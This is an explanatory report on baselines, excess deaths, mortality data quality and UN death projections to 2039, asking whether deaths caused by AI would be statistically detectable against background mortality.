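# Background mortality and the detectability of AI-caused excess deaths through the 2030s

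## What it means for a death toll to be visible

The United Nations projects about 67.8 million deaths in 2030, or roughly 186,000 a day (Statistics Times, *World death and birth rate*, 2024). If artificial intelligence (AI) caused another 100,000 deaths that year, it would be an enormous disaster, with more than 250 times the 394 deaths that IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted on board commercial aircraft in 2025. Yet 100,000 is about the number of people who ordinarily die in thirteen hours, and would add only about 0.15% to the world's deaths that year. Even without those deaths, the UN expects the annual total to grow by almost 1.1 million between 2029 and 2030.

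AI might kill people in very different ways. A product can fail, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal person or a diagnostic tool misses a cancer. A driverless car or an automated chemical plant can have an accident. Armies can let AI choose targets, and criminals can use a model to build a pathogen or shut down a hospital's computers. Less directly, the power stations that supply data centres pollute the air, and people who lose their jobs to automation may suffer worse health as a result.

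### The basic terms

This section illustrates its definitions with an invented country and assumed figures. Demographers expect 100,000 deaths there in the coming year if AI has no effect. AI systems then cause 500 deaths and prevent 300, and a bad influenza season unrelated to AI adds 2,800. Registrars count 103,000 deaths that year.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The number of deaths expected in a period if the cause under study were absent | 100,000 |
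| Excess deaths | Observed deaths minus the baseline, from all causes together | 103,000 − 100,000 = 3,000 |
| P-score | Excess deaths as a percentage of the baseline | 3,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3% |
| AI-attributable deaths | Deaths that would not have occurred when they did without the AI systems in question | 500 |
| Net effect | Deaths that AI causes minus deaths that it prevents | 500 − 300 = 200 |
| Background mortality | The deaths that occur in a population whatever AI does | 103,000 − 500 = 102,500 |

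Background mortality and the baseline are easy to confuse. The 102,500 background deaths include unforeseen influenza deaths and leave out the 300 people whom AI kept alive. The baseline of 100,000 is the demographers' estimate of deaths without AI, made before they knew about the influenza.

The P-score makes populations of different sizes and ages comparable. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Iran and Germany. Each had about 83 million people in 2019, but almost two and a half times as many died in Germany, whose population is much older. An excess of 100,000 deaths would therefore mean a much higher P-score in Iran.

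A single relation connects the terms:

Observed deaths = baseline + AI-caused deaths − AI-prevented deaths + everything else that changed

In symbols, D = B + C − V + R, and in the invented country 103,000 = 100,000 + 500 − 300 + 2,800. Excess deaths are D − B, which equals C − V + R. Registrars count D and demographers estimate B, but subtracting B from D gives only the net total of the other three terms. An excess of 3,000 fits the example above, but it fits equally well a country where AI killed nobody and influenza killed 3,000, or one where AI killed 3,000 and the influenza season was ordinary. R also includes any error in the estimate of B.

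The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much excess deaths can differ from deaths attributed to a specific cause. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* notes that restrictions on movement may have reduced road deaths and that social distancing may have reduced influenza deaths. Overloaded hospitals had the opposite effect, increasing deaths. The United States had roughly 480,000 excess deaths in 2020 against 350,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths, while Msemburi and colleagues found that France had fewer excess deaths than reported COVID-19 deaths across 2020 and 2021. A count of deaths caused by AI could likewise be higher or lower than the excess, and neither result would show that the count was wrong.

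### Why the baseline and the deaths themselves are slippery

A baseline must be estimated because it is the number of deaths that would have occurred without the disaster. Our World in Data stopped using the average of the previous five years as its baseline because that method ignores trends such as population growth and ageing. The UN projects an average of 64.8 million deaths a year for 2025 to 2029 and 67.8 million deaths for 2030. Measured against that average, there would appear to be 3.1 million excess deaths in 2030, a P-score of 4.7%, even if nothing unusual happened. That error is about thirty times as large as the imagined disaster of 100,000 deaths.

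More careful methods can also go wrong, even in a country with good death registration. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated Germany's excess for 2020 and 2021 at 195,000 deaths. They later found that an upward adjustment to the 2016–2018 counts had made 2019 look like a dip. Their flexible curve followed the dip, so the expected deaths came out too low. Changing the baseline to a straight line fitted to unadjusted data lowered the estimate by 73,000, to 122,000.

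The definition of AI-attributable deaths includes the phrase "when they did" because, as *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out, everyone dies exactly once, so a harmful exposure can advance a death but cannot create an extra one. *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* (2010), a report by the British expert committee COMEAP, applies the same reasoning to cleaner air, which delays deaths and lengthens lives.

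If AI brings a death forward from 2031 to 2030, the 2030 total rises by one and the 2031 total falls by one. If it brings a death forward from December to March of the same year, the annual total does not change. Both deaths are AI-attributable under the definition. A cause that mostly killed people who were already close to death could therefore kill many people and leave little cumulative excess over a few years, whereas the excess from one that killed healthy twenty-year-olds would last for decades, until the years when they would otherwise have died.

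### Names, totals and causes

Deaths from AI could be visible in any of three senses. People might be able to identify the individuals who died, measure a rise in total deaths, or trace that rise to AI. Deaths that are visible in one sense may not be visible in the others.

Identified deaths here are individual deaths that a court, investigator, database or news report has linked to AI. Air crashes show how complete identification can be. Air India flight 171 crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Asia News Network's *Air India crash* (2025) reported that the authorities identified all 260 within weeks, 254 through DNA and six through facial recognition. Yet about 260 people die worldwide every two minutes, so no analyst could detect the crash in the global death total for 2025. Identifying every victim also does not establish what caused the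 crash. Britain's Department for Transport was still waiting for the final investigation report on the first anniversary, according to its *Air India Flight AI-171 anniversary statement* (2026).

Air pollution is almost the reverse case. The Health Effects Institute (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to it, about one in eight worldwide, including half of all deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than a quarter of those from dementia. Doctors cannot tell which individual deaths it caused. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* (Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues, 2024) explains that causes of disease generally leave no specific signature in the body. Even a lung cancer caused by smoking looks like any other lung cancer, so nobody can count the toll by adding up death certificates.

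Researchers calculate the death toll from air pollution rather than counting individual deaths. They estimate how many people are exposed to each level of pollution, use long-term studies to find the increase in death rates associated with that level, and compare the result with a hypothetical population that is identical except that it breathes cleaner air. The Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants did this for the United Kingdom in 2008. It assumed that death rates rise by 6% for every 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, applied this to the roughly 9 micrograms that came from human activity, and estimated an effect equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths. The committee thought the true figure could be anywhere from a sixth of that to double.

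The committee also insisted on describing the toll as "equivalent" to 29,000 deaths. The same loss of life would average eleven and a half years per victim if pollution were the sole cause of 29,000 deaths, or six months per person if it had influenced the timing of every death in the country. The committee considered both extremes very unlikely. It speculated that pollution had contributed to the earlier deaths of up to 200,000 people, who lost about two years each.

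Pollution deaths do not appear as a jump in the annual totals, because they recur every year and are already part of the trend from which statisticians project. The same could happen with deaths caused by AI if the harm built up over a decade, through dirtier air or lost livelihoods. A baseline fitted to the later years of that decade would include some of those deaths, so the measured excess would be too small.

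A pandemic's deaths show clearly in mortality totals. WHO (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Global deaths were 6.2% above the expected level in 2020 and 17.9% above it in 2021. Nobody seriously disputes that the virus drove the rise, but its origin remains disputed. WHO (2025) reports an international advisory group's conclusion that the weight of the available evidence suggests a spillover from animals. WHO's director-general nevertheless kept every hypothesis open, including a laboratory leak, because China had not shared genetic sequences and other information the group needed. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the true origin.

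The pandemic is the most worrying of these precedents for AI. If someone used a model to help design a pathogen that caused a pandemic, the deaths would be obvious in most countries' statistics, and death certificates might name the disease. Determining whether those deaths would have happened without AI would require other evidence, such as laboratory records and logs of the model's use.

### Telling a rise from ordinary scatter

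Whether a rise in deaths is measurable depends on how much deaths vary around their trend even in uneventful years. Statisticians describe the typical size of this scatter by its standard deviation. If the invented country's deaths in four uneventful years were 1,400 above the trend, 200 below it, 1,400 below it and 200 above it, the squares of these gaps would average 1,000,000, and the standard deviation would be the square root of that, or 1,000 deaths. (With so short a record, a statistician would divide the sum of the squares by less than four and get a somewhat larger figure.) If the gaps follow a bell curve, deaths fall within one standard deviation of the trend in about two years in three, and within two standard deviations in about 95% of years.

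Now suppose the health ministry raises an alarm whenever deaths exceed 102,000, which is two standard deviations above the baseline. About one ordinary year in 44 will exceed that threshold by chance, so the ministry has accepted a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

Statistical power is the probability that the alarm goes off when there are added deaths. If a new cause adds 500 deaths, the total crosses the line only about 7% of the time. The power is 16% for 1,000 added deaths, 50% for 2,000, and 84% for 3,000. The ministry could make false alarms much rarer by raising the line to 103,000, but the power to detect 3,000 added deaths would then drop to 50%. It can improve both at once only by reducing the scatter.

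*The demographic and geographic impact of the COVID pandemic* estimates excess deaths in Bulgaria and Eastern Europe in 2020. It fits a normal level for each week or month of the year and a straight-line trend to the deaths of 2015–2019, then extends the trend to 2020 to get the expected deaths. It subtracts these from the observed deaths and divides the excess by its standard deviation. A larger ratio makes the excess harder to attribute to chance.

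In the invented country, the year with 103,000 deaths sets off the ministry's alarm. The alarm correctly signals an unusual year, but an official who blamed AI would be wrong about nearly all of the excess, which influenza caused. In a year with ordinary influenza, the 500 deaths that AI caused would most likely not set off the alarm, especially since AI also prevented 300. The absence of an alarm would therefore be poor evidence that AI had killed nobody. The minimum detectable increment is the smallest number of added deaths that a stated test would detect with a stated probability. For an 84% chance of detection, the ministry's minimum is 3,000 deaths, six times the number that AI caused.

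## Counting the world's deaths

No office counts every death in the world, as registrars did in the invented country, so the global total is an estimate. Three bodies have published different estimates for 2023. The United Nations puts the number at about 61.7 million, and WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* puts it at 61 million. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), led by the University of Washington, estimates 60.1 million, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 59.0 to 61.1 million. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 1.6 million deaths, sixteen times the 100,000 in the imagined AI disaster.

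### From registers and surveys to a total

The best source is civil registration, in which relatives, doctors or hospitals report each death to a government office. According to Gerland's *Insights from the World Population Prospects* (2025), 68% of countries and territories register at least 90% of their deaths. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* covers 237 countries and areas. Its demographers judged that registration records, or estimates from other research groups, were good enough to give death rates by age and sex in 120 of them, and relied on models for the other 117.

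Even where records are good, the demographers correct for deaths that nobody registered, usually smooth the rates over several years, and fill any gaps in the series. They extend the trend to 2023 where the records stop earlier. They also check the death rates of the very old, which tend to come out too low because people misstate their ages.

To correct for unregistered deaths, demographers divide the number of registered deaths by the share of all deaths they think were registered. Suppose registrars record 80,000 deaths and demographers think this is 80% of the total. Their estimate is 80,000 ÷ 0.80 = 100,000. If registrars actually recorded only 78%, the true number would be about 102,600, and the estimate would be 2.5% too low. Also, if registration improves from 78% to 80% in a year when deaths stay the same, and nobody notices the improvement, deaths will appear to rise by 2.6%.

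Where registration is poor, demographers turn to surveys and censuses. Interviewers ask women about each child they have had and whether the child is still alive. They ask households which members died in the past twelve months, and ask adults whether their parents, siblings and spouses are living. Demographers use the answers to estimate the probability that a newborn will die before age five and the probability that a 15-year-old will die before age 60.

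Surveys of this kind are too small to reveal a modest rise in deaths in a single year. In a country where 7 people in every 1,000 die annually, a survey of 15,000 households of five people each should find about 525 deaths for one year. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 23 (the square root of 525), or more than 4%, even if every family remembered every death and its date correctly.

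Demographers still have to estimate death rates for every other age, and they use a model life table to do it. A life table lists the probability of dying at each age. A model life table gives a typical pattern derived from populations with good records, and demographers choose the one that best fits the few rates they have measured. The UN team matched the tables to infant, under-five and adult mortality for 20 countries, and to under-five mortality alone for nine. A cause of death that killed only adults could not change the estimates for those nine countries unless demographers added its deaths separately. The team had to make a similar adjustment for AIDS, which distorts the usual pattern because it kills mostly adults of reproductive age. It built a special model for 23 countries with severe HIV epidemics.

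The last step is bookkeeping. In any country and period,

Population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration

Suppose one census counts 10 million people and the next, ten years later, counts 11.5 million. In between there were 3 million births, and 500,000 more people left than arrived. The equation then gives 1 million deaths, because 10 + 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 11.5. If the demographers' own estimate of deaths differs much from that, they adjust the deaths, the births, the migration or the census count until the figures agree.

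Errors in the censuses make this check less accurate. If the second census missed 100,000 people, less than 1% of the population, the true number of deaths was 900,000 and the equation overstates it by 11%. Some governments follow a census with a smaller survey to estimate how many people it missed, but the UN team had such surveys for only 320 of the 1,910 censuses it used, and predicted the error in the others with a model. The equation also gives only a ten-year total, so it cannot show whether an unusual number of people died in any one year.

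### Why the three totals differ

All three groups draw on many of the same registers, censuses and surveys, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how they fill the gaps. The UN matches model life tables to a few measured rates. GBD's researchers use regression to predict death rates from a country's level of development and exposure to health risks, then adjust the predictions towards the available data. WHO produces its own life tables, which WHO (2024) describes as a basic input to all its mortality estimates. An error in one country's life table can therefore affect WHO's estimates for every cause of death in that country.

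The groups also finished at different times. The UN published its estimates in July 2024, GBD in October 2025, and WHO (2026) released its latest set on 2 October 2026, so the later teams could use records that had not reached the earlier ones. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) added 312 country-years of registered causes of death, each covering one country for one year, to those GBD had used before.

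New data and methods can greatly change estimates of past death rates. In its 2023 round, GBD raised its estimates of death rates among 5- to 14-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa by an average of 87% for the years 1950 to 2021. It raised those for women aged 15 to 29 by 61% and lowered those for people over 50 by 13%. These revisions came mostly from changes to GBD's model.

If the UN's figure of 61.7 million is right, the true number lies outside GBD's 95% uncertainty interval. Such an interval mostly accounts for errors that could occur even if the researchers' general approach is sound, so it can be too narrow when the approach itself is in doubt.

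If GBD's totals were 1.6 million too low every year, the error would cancel out when an analyst compared one year with the next, and a sudden rise would still show. An error of that size therefore doesn't mean that AI could kill 1.6 million people a year without anyone noticing. The main danger is mixing sources. An analyst who took the expected number of deaths from GBD and the observed number from the UN would find 1.6 million excess deaths in an ordinary year. Comparing two editions of the same series can cause the same problem, because both the UN and GBD revise their past figures in each new edition.

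Errors also don't cancel when the yearly figures come from a model. Modelled figures change smoothly from year to year even if actual deaths did not, so an extra 20,000 deaths in a country without death registration may never appear in them. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) warns that its modelled estimates are considerably uncertain, and some of them cover countries with no underlying data.

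### How many deaths have a known cause

An analyst looking for the effects of AI would want to know what people died of as well as how many died. WHO has worked out how much of this information exists for 2023:

| Deaths in 2023 | Number | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 61 million | 100% |
| Countries reported a cause to WHO | 21 million | 34% |
| The cause had a detailed code | 15 million | 25% |
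| The detailed code gave a meaningful cause | 12 million | 20% |

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list that doctors and statisticians use for causes of death. A detailed code can be as specific as X30, which means exposure to excessive natural heat. The last step in the table removes deaths with a vague or unspecified cause. No code identifies AI, so even the best 12 million records would show only the immediate cause, such as a suicide or a road crash.

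Causes of death are missing partly because many people die without a doctor present. In the Solomon Islands, nearly 80% of deaths occur outside formal health facilities, according to ESCAP's *World Health Summit Panel addresses gaps in global mortality data* (2025). Researchers can sometimes infer the likely cause through a verbal autopsy, in which they ask relatives about the dead person's symptoms.

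Most knowledge of the world's causes of death therefore comes from models. WHO attributes 33 million deaths in 2023 to the ten leading causes, almost three times the number of deaths for which it has a meaningful cause on record. GBD estimates deaths from 292 causes in 204 countries and territories. For most causes, it tries many statistical models, tests how well each predicts data set aside for the purpose, and combines the results. This is a reasonable way to estimate stroke deaths in a country with few records, but it is much less useful for detecting a new cause of death there, because the models learn from past data and from other countries.

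It is hard to say whether the records are getting better. SBS's *No cause for more than half world's deaths* reported a WHO figure of 27 million deaths with a registered cause out of 56 million in 2015. The share was lower in 2023, at 21 million out of 61 million, but WHO may have defined the two figures differently, and some countries may not yet have sent in their 2023 data.

### How late the numbers arrive

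At the end of 2025, only 18% of countries were sending mortality data to WHO within a year, and nearly a third had never sent any data on causes of death, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026). A third of countries met WHO's standard for high-quality mortality data, while about half had poor data or none.

The UN's 2024 estimates show what this means in practice. By March 2024, four months before publication, the UN Population Division had the following data from countries that register at least 90% of deaths:

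| Year of death | Countries with registered deaths by age and sex | Share of the world's deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 106 | 35% |
| 2021 | 100 | 30% |
| 2022 | 51 | 15% |
| 2023 | 5 | 1% |

The UN had detailed registration data for only about one in a hundred of the 61.7 million deaths it estimated for 2023 in the 2024 edition of its estimates. It also had weekly or monthly death counts from a number of countries, though without full detail, and the total was largely an extension of earlier trends. The UN normally updates its estimates every two years, but in 2026 the UN Population Division was still presenting the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

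Ukraine compiles death counts quickly, even in wartime. *Demographic Collapse* (Andriiko, 2026), a Ukrainian-language news article, gives the justice ministry's count of 259,853 registered deaths for January to June 2026. The article appeared by early September, about two months after the period ended, and analysts had already recognised the first officially recorded increase in deaths in five years. The count is incomplete, however, because registrars cannot include deaths that nobody reports to them, such as many of those in occupied territory. Ukraine last held a census in 2001, and without a reliable population figure it is hard to tell whether a change in deaths reflects a change in the risk of dying or in the number of people living there.

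Yemen is at the other extreme. When the UN prepared its estimates for 2023, its most recent data on adult mortality in Yemen came from 2008 or earlier. A rise in adult deaths there in 2023 could have entered the UN's figures only if someone had estimated it separately. Yemen last held a census in 2004, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984, and Lebanon in 1932.

Household surveys are the main substitute in many poor countries, and their future is uncertain. The most important programme is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States funded for forty years. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029, and more than two dozen active surveys stopped, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (2026). That July, the Gates Foundation gave the DHS Program a three-year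 emergency grant, which has let it keep its data available and complete some of the surveys.

The programme has recovered somewhat since then. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (May 2026) reported that 15 surveys were under way and six datasets had come out in the previous six months. The Gates Foundation had committed $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. But the Gates grant ends in 2028, and the foundation has had little success attracting other donors. A UN task force plans to propose a long-term solution in March 2027.

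Losing these surveys would hardly affect estimates for rich countries. Worldwide, they supply 9% of the adult mortality data behind the UN's estimates and 16% of the data on children under five. In the least developed countries the shares are 48% and 57%, and in a few countries the DHS provides 80% to 90% of all the data the UN uses. At the meeting PRB covered, John Wilmoth, director of the UN Population Division, said that certain countries would have almost no data without the DHS. If the programme ends in 2028, the UN would have to estimate deaths there in the 2030s from increasingly old surveys, which would make an effect of AI even harder to detect.

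There have been some gains too. The UN used 79 more censuses for its 2024 edition than for the previous one, and ESCAP reports that Vietnam has approved a new national programme to improve the registration of births and deaths. Such programmes help in the long run, but while registration is improving they can produce the false rise in deaths described above.

### Deaths that somebody has to add

Smooth estimates can hide sudden rises in deaths from wars and disasters. If an earthquake killed 10,000 people in a country whose death rates the UN averages over five years, the average would spread those deaths out as roughly 2,000 a year, and the earthquake would almost disappear. A model life table based on an old survey would not include them at all.

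The UN Population Division therefore adds crisis mortality, the deaths from wars, disasters and epidemics, to its smooth estimates. It has done this systematically since its 2022 edition, for years going back to 1950. The 2024 edition includes crisis deaths in 7,306 country-years, about two-fifths of the total. They add up to about 66 million: 20.6 million from famines, 20.5 million from conflicts, 18.5 million from COVID-19 and 6.5 million from natural disasters.

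The death tolls come mostly from databases that other organisations maintain. The UN uses EM-DAT, an international disaster database, for floods, storms and earthquakes. It uses several sources for wars, including the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and ACLED, which both record violent events around the world. WHO supplies figures for cholera, and for COVID-19 in countries without adequate registration. The sources often disagree or overlap, and some give only a range of deaths, so the demographers have to choose a number for each crisis.

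They then need to know the age and sex of the victims, which the databases often lack. Suppose a flood kills 2,000 people. The demographers start with a standard pattern of how the risk of dying in a flood varies by age and sex, and apply it to the country's population. If this gives 1,600 deaths, they multiply all the rates by 1.25 to match the reported toll, then add the result to the country's ordinary death rates. The standard patterns for different kinds of crisis come from studies of 164 events in 57 countries, the earliest in 1348. The UN had better information for some recent wars. For Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, for example, it used data that the news outlets Mediazona and Meduza had collected.

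The US Census Bureau, which publishes its own estimates for more than 220 countries and areas, also adds deaths from crises manually. Around the start of November 2026, it added new data on two disasters that had happened more than three years earlier, in 2023, according to Tulsa Today's *Census Releases Population Estimates* (2026). The earthquake in Turkey killed an estimated 53,000 people and raised the country's annual deaths by nearly 7% from the year before. Floods in Libya killed more than 13,000 people, which raised deaths by 22% and cut life expectancy from 73.4 years to 71.2.

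Libya's series jumps because statisticians added an estimate of 13,000 flood deaths to it, so a jump like this can't confirm the estimate. Had they added 8,000 or 20,000 instead, the jump would have been smaller or larger.

The same would be true of a disaster that AI caused. Suppose an attack on a chemical plant killed 30,000 people in a country with poor death registration, and the first reports put the toll at 50,000. If a disaster database recorded that figure and nobody corrected it, the UN's total would rise by about 50,000. A forecaster who then cited the UN total as evidence that 50,000 people had died would be counting the same report twice. But if AI caused 30,000 deaths spread over a year and many towns, disaster databases might not record them as an event, and the UN's estimate might not rise at all.

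Where registrars record every death and demographers have not smoothed the data, the UN uses the registered deaths even in crisis years and adds nothing from the databases. A rise in deaths in such a country comes from individual death records, so it is an independent check on the toll that journalists and disaster researchers have reported.

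## Projecting deaths without an AI effect to 2039

An analyst who wants to recognise excess deaths in 2035 first needs to know how many deaths to expect that year. For the world as a whole, the usual starting point is the UN's medium projection, which averages several thousand simulated futures. Statistics Times (2025) reproduces the annual series:

| Year | Projected deaths | Deaths per 1,000 people |
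|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 63.6 million | 7.67 |
| 2030 | 67.8 million | 7.92 |
| 2035 | 73.7 million | 8.30 |
| 2039 | 78.7 million | 8.63 |
| 2030–2039 in total | 731.7 million | |

These figures come from the UN's 2024 edition, which is still the latest. Our World in Data expects to update its copy of the series, *Number of deaths* (2024), in July 2027. A new edition will probably change every number in the table.

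During the 2030s the projected total grows by between 1.13 and 1.26 million every year.

### Why deaths rise as people live longer

The UN Population Division expects global life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. It may seem odd that deaths should go up at the same time. The reason is that there will be more people, and especially more old people. An imaginary country with only two age groups shows how this works (all the figures are assumptions):

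| | People | Deaths per 1,000 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, under 65 | 900,000 | 2 | 1,800 |
| Today, 65 and over | 100,000 | 50 | 5,000 |
| In ten years, under 65 | 900,000 | 1.8 | 1,620 |
| In ten years, 65 and over | 150,000 | 45 | 6,750 |

Death rates fall by a tenth in both groups, but total deaths rise by 23%, from 6,800 to 8,370. Deaths per 1,000 people of all ages also rise, from 6.8 to 8.0. If death rates within each group had not fallen, there would have been 9,300 deaths.

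The real world is ageing almost as fast. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2019, Volume II* projected that the number of people aged 65 and over would grow by 37% between 2020 and 2030, while the whole population grew by less than 10%. The 2024 edition projects 265 million people aged 80 or over by the mid-2030s, more than the number of infants.

Annual deaths rise by 10.9 million between 2030 and 2039. Population growth alone would add about 4.4 million if the number of deaths per 1,000 people stayed at its 2030 level. The other 6.5 million is the increase from ageing minus the deaths avoided by falling death rates at each age.

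### How the UN projects mortality

The UN's demographers project life expectancy first and derive death rates from it. They begin with women. Historically, life expectancy has risen slowly at first, then quickly as hygiene, vaccines and basic medicine stopped children from dying of infections, and then slowly again once most deaths came from heart disease, cancer and other diseases of old age. The UN Population Division fits a curve of this shape to each country's gains since 1950, and also draws on the experience of other countries. It then moves forward one year at a time:

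Next year's life expectancy = this year's + the gain that the curve gives at this level + a random change

Suppose women in some country can expect to live 75 years and the curve gives a gain of 0.2 years. Next year's expected figure is 75.2, but the random change might make it 74.9 or 75.5. The demographers repeat this step for every year to 2100 and simulate 10,000 such paths for each country. The mean of the paths is the standard projection, and their spread gives the probability ranges. The 95% range for a given year contains 95% of that year's simulated values.

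A second model projects the gap between women's and men's life expectancy, and the demographers subtract it from women's life expectancy to get men's. They then work out death rates for each age that match the projected life expectancy. For 25 countries with very good records, including Japan and the United States, they extend the country's own age pattern. For most others, they use a typical pattern of decline in death rates. Finally, they apply the rates to the population. Some of the people who are 70 in 2030 die that year, and the rest are 71 in 2031.

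The projections still depend heavily on human judgement. The demographers thought the model was too optimistic about 56 countries and areas, including Brazil and Nigeria, and too pessimistic about 24, including Japan and the Netherlands. They adjusted its settings for these using the record of the leading countries in each region. They also left 2020 to 2023 out of the fit and assumed that life expectancy returned to its pre-pandemic path in 2024. For five countries with more recent crises, among them Syria and Türkiye, they assumed a gradual recovery over 2024 and 2025.

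### How far past projections have missed

Forecasters rarely report how accurate they expect their results to be, as Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, pointed out. One way to find out is to compare what the UN has projected for the same years in different editions. The figures here are annual deaths per 1,000 people:

| UN edition | 2005–2010 | 2025–2030 |
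|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 2019 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

The first row comes from a copy of the 2008 figures in *mortality rate*, a page on the medical reference site meddic. The second comes from the UN Population Division, and the third averages the annual rates in Statistics Times.

In 2008 the UN projected a death rate for 2025–2030 that was 0.7 per 1,000 people higher than its current projection, a difference of about 6 million deaths a year. Most of the error was in the starting level, since a gap of 0.6 per 1,000 already existed in 2005–2010. The UN now thinks it overestimated how many people were dying at the time. Its projection of how the rate would change over the next twenty years was much better.

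An analyst who has only an old projection can avoid mixing editions by applying its percentage growth to the latest estimate for the starting year.

The change between the 2019 and 2024 editions is smaller. The UN projected 332.0 million deaths between mid-2025 and mid-2030 in the 2019 edition and 326.2 million in the 2024 edition, so the earlier projection was 1.8% higher, or about 1.2 million deaths a year. The pandemic may be part of the reason, since it killed many old people who would otherwise have died later in the 2020s. Population size does not explain the difference, because the 2024 edition projects slightly more people in 2030 than the 2019 edition did.

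None of these comparisons checks a projection against the true figure, because 2025–2030 has barely begun and even the past figures are estimates. The evaluations with a longer record cover population size, not deaths. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) examined UN projections of the world's population in 2000, made from 1958 onward. Their average error was 2.8%, and the worst, from 1968, was 7% too high. Our World in Data also found that most of the UN's past population projections were close.

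Projections for single countries missed by much more, an average of 4.8% after five years and 17% after thirty. Projections of the world total are more accurate because some countries' errors cancel out others', but errors for large countries still matter a great deal. The demographer Bulatao found that about half of the error in a typical world projection came from six countries, with China, India, Nigeria and the United States especially important.

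According to the National Research Council, wrong assumptions about fertility caused three to four times as much error in population projections as wrong assumptions about mortality. Most of the error from fertility would not carry over to projected deaths, because nearly everyone who will die in 2039 is already alive. Children under five accounted for fewer than 5 million deaths in 2023, about 8% of the total, so even a 10% error in the number of births would change total deaths by less than 1%.

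Errors at the oldest ages matter more. In projections fifteen years ahead for Europe and Northern America, the UN underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by 12%, largely because old people's death rates fell faster than it had expected. Overestimating death rates raises the projected number of deaths, but it also leaves too few old people in the projection, which lowers that number. For sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, projections twenty years ahead put life expectancy almost five years too high, probably in part because of HIV/AIDS.

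The pandemic provides a rough way to convert an error in life expectancy into deaths. Global life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the height of the pandemic, a drop of 1.7 years. If deaths had kept growing as they did from 2015 to 2019, they would have reached 59.4 million in 2021. The UN's estimate for that year is 69.7 million, 17% higher. An error of one year in life expectancy therefore corresponds to an error of roughly 10% in annual deaths.

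Between the 2022 and 2024 editions of its projections, the UN lowered projected life expectancy in 2050 by about 0.3 years, which corresponds to about 3% of deaths. Population Connection's *New United Nations Population Estimates and Projections* gives the 2022 edition's figure for 2050 as 77.2 years. The 2024 edition projects 77.4 years in 2054, which implies about 76.9 in 2050.

### What the probability ranges leave out

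The UN Population Division publishes 80% and 95% ranges alongside its medium projection. For deaths and other totals, it derives these ranges from 2,000 projections per country, each with a different simulated path of fertility, life expectancy and migration. The ranges are useful but understate the full baseline error because they ignore uncertainty about the current population and death rates. The 2008 edition shows how large an error in the starting level can be.

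The projected ranges also give too little weight to disasters that strike many countries at once. The demographers removed the pandemic years before fitting the model, so those years did not widen the spread of simulated paths. This was reasonable because nobody knows which year will bring the next pandemic, and a projection that spread its expected deaths evenly over the century would be slightly too high in most years and far too low in one. But it means the ranges cover only the uncertainty that would remain if there were no pandemics.

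The UN's annual series contains two very large jumps in deaths since 1950. During the famine in China, deaths worldwide rose from 46.5 million in 1958 to 54.6 million in 1960, then fell to 46.1 million in 1962. The peak was about 18% above the level on either side, almost the same as the jump in 2021. Two jumps in 74 years are too few to give a reliable probability, but ruling out a third before 2040 would be unwise.

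Wars usually have a smaller effect on the global total. In 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, deaths worldwide were about 0.8 million, or 1.6%, above the average of 1993 and 1995. That is still eight times the imagined AI disaster of 100,000 deaths. A war between large countries could kill far more people, and no model of past gains in life expectancy can predict when one will start.

Cuts to foreign aid can also raise deaths above the projection, though more gradually. The UN published its figures in July 2024, about six months before the Trump administration began to dismantle the US Agency for International Development (USAID). For 60 countries and areas that have had serious HIV epidemics, its demographers assumed that treatment would reach at least 90% coverage by 2050, which will be harder with less money.

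Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Lancet* that the USAID cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 8.5 to 19.7 million). They studied 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021 and found that death rates were lower where USAID spent more per person, after adjusting for other differences between countries. They used this relationship to simulate deaths with and without the cuts. Fourteen million is about 3.6% of the deaths the UN projects from 2025 to 2030.

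That estimate may be too high. It depends on aid having caused the lower death rates, but countries that received a lot of American money often received money from other donors too, which makes the effects hard to separate. The same method gives an estimate of almost 92 million deaths prevented by USAID in 21 years, equal to nearly 8% of all deaths in the world over that period. That seems like a lot for one agency. The forecast will also be too high if governments or other donors replace much of the lost funding. Still, even the bottom of the range is about 1.4 million deaths a year.

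Deaths from aid cuts would be hard to confirm, because the same cuts halted many household surveys in poor countries. They would also be easy to confuse with deaths from an AI harm that grew over the same years. An analyst who found 2 million unexpected deaths in 2030 would have to consider aid cuts as a cause long before considering AI.

### Medical progress that may come from AI

The UN's medium projection may already include some benefits of AI. The UN's demographers assume that life expectancy will keep rising much as it has in the past, whatever the source of the improvement, and some of the progress in the 2030s may come from AI systems that help to discover drugs or read scans. A baseline without AI would exclude those benefits, so it would have more deaths than the UN's.

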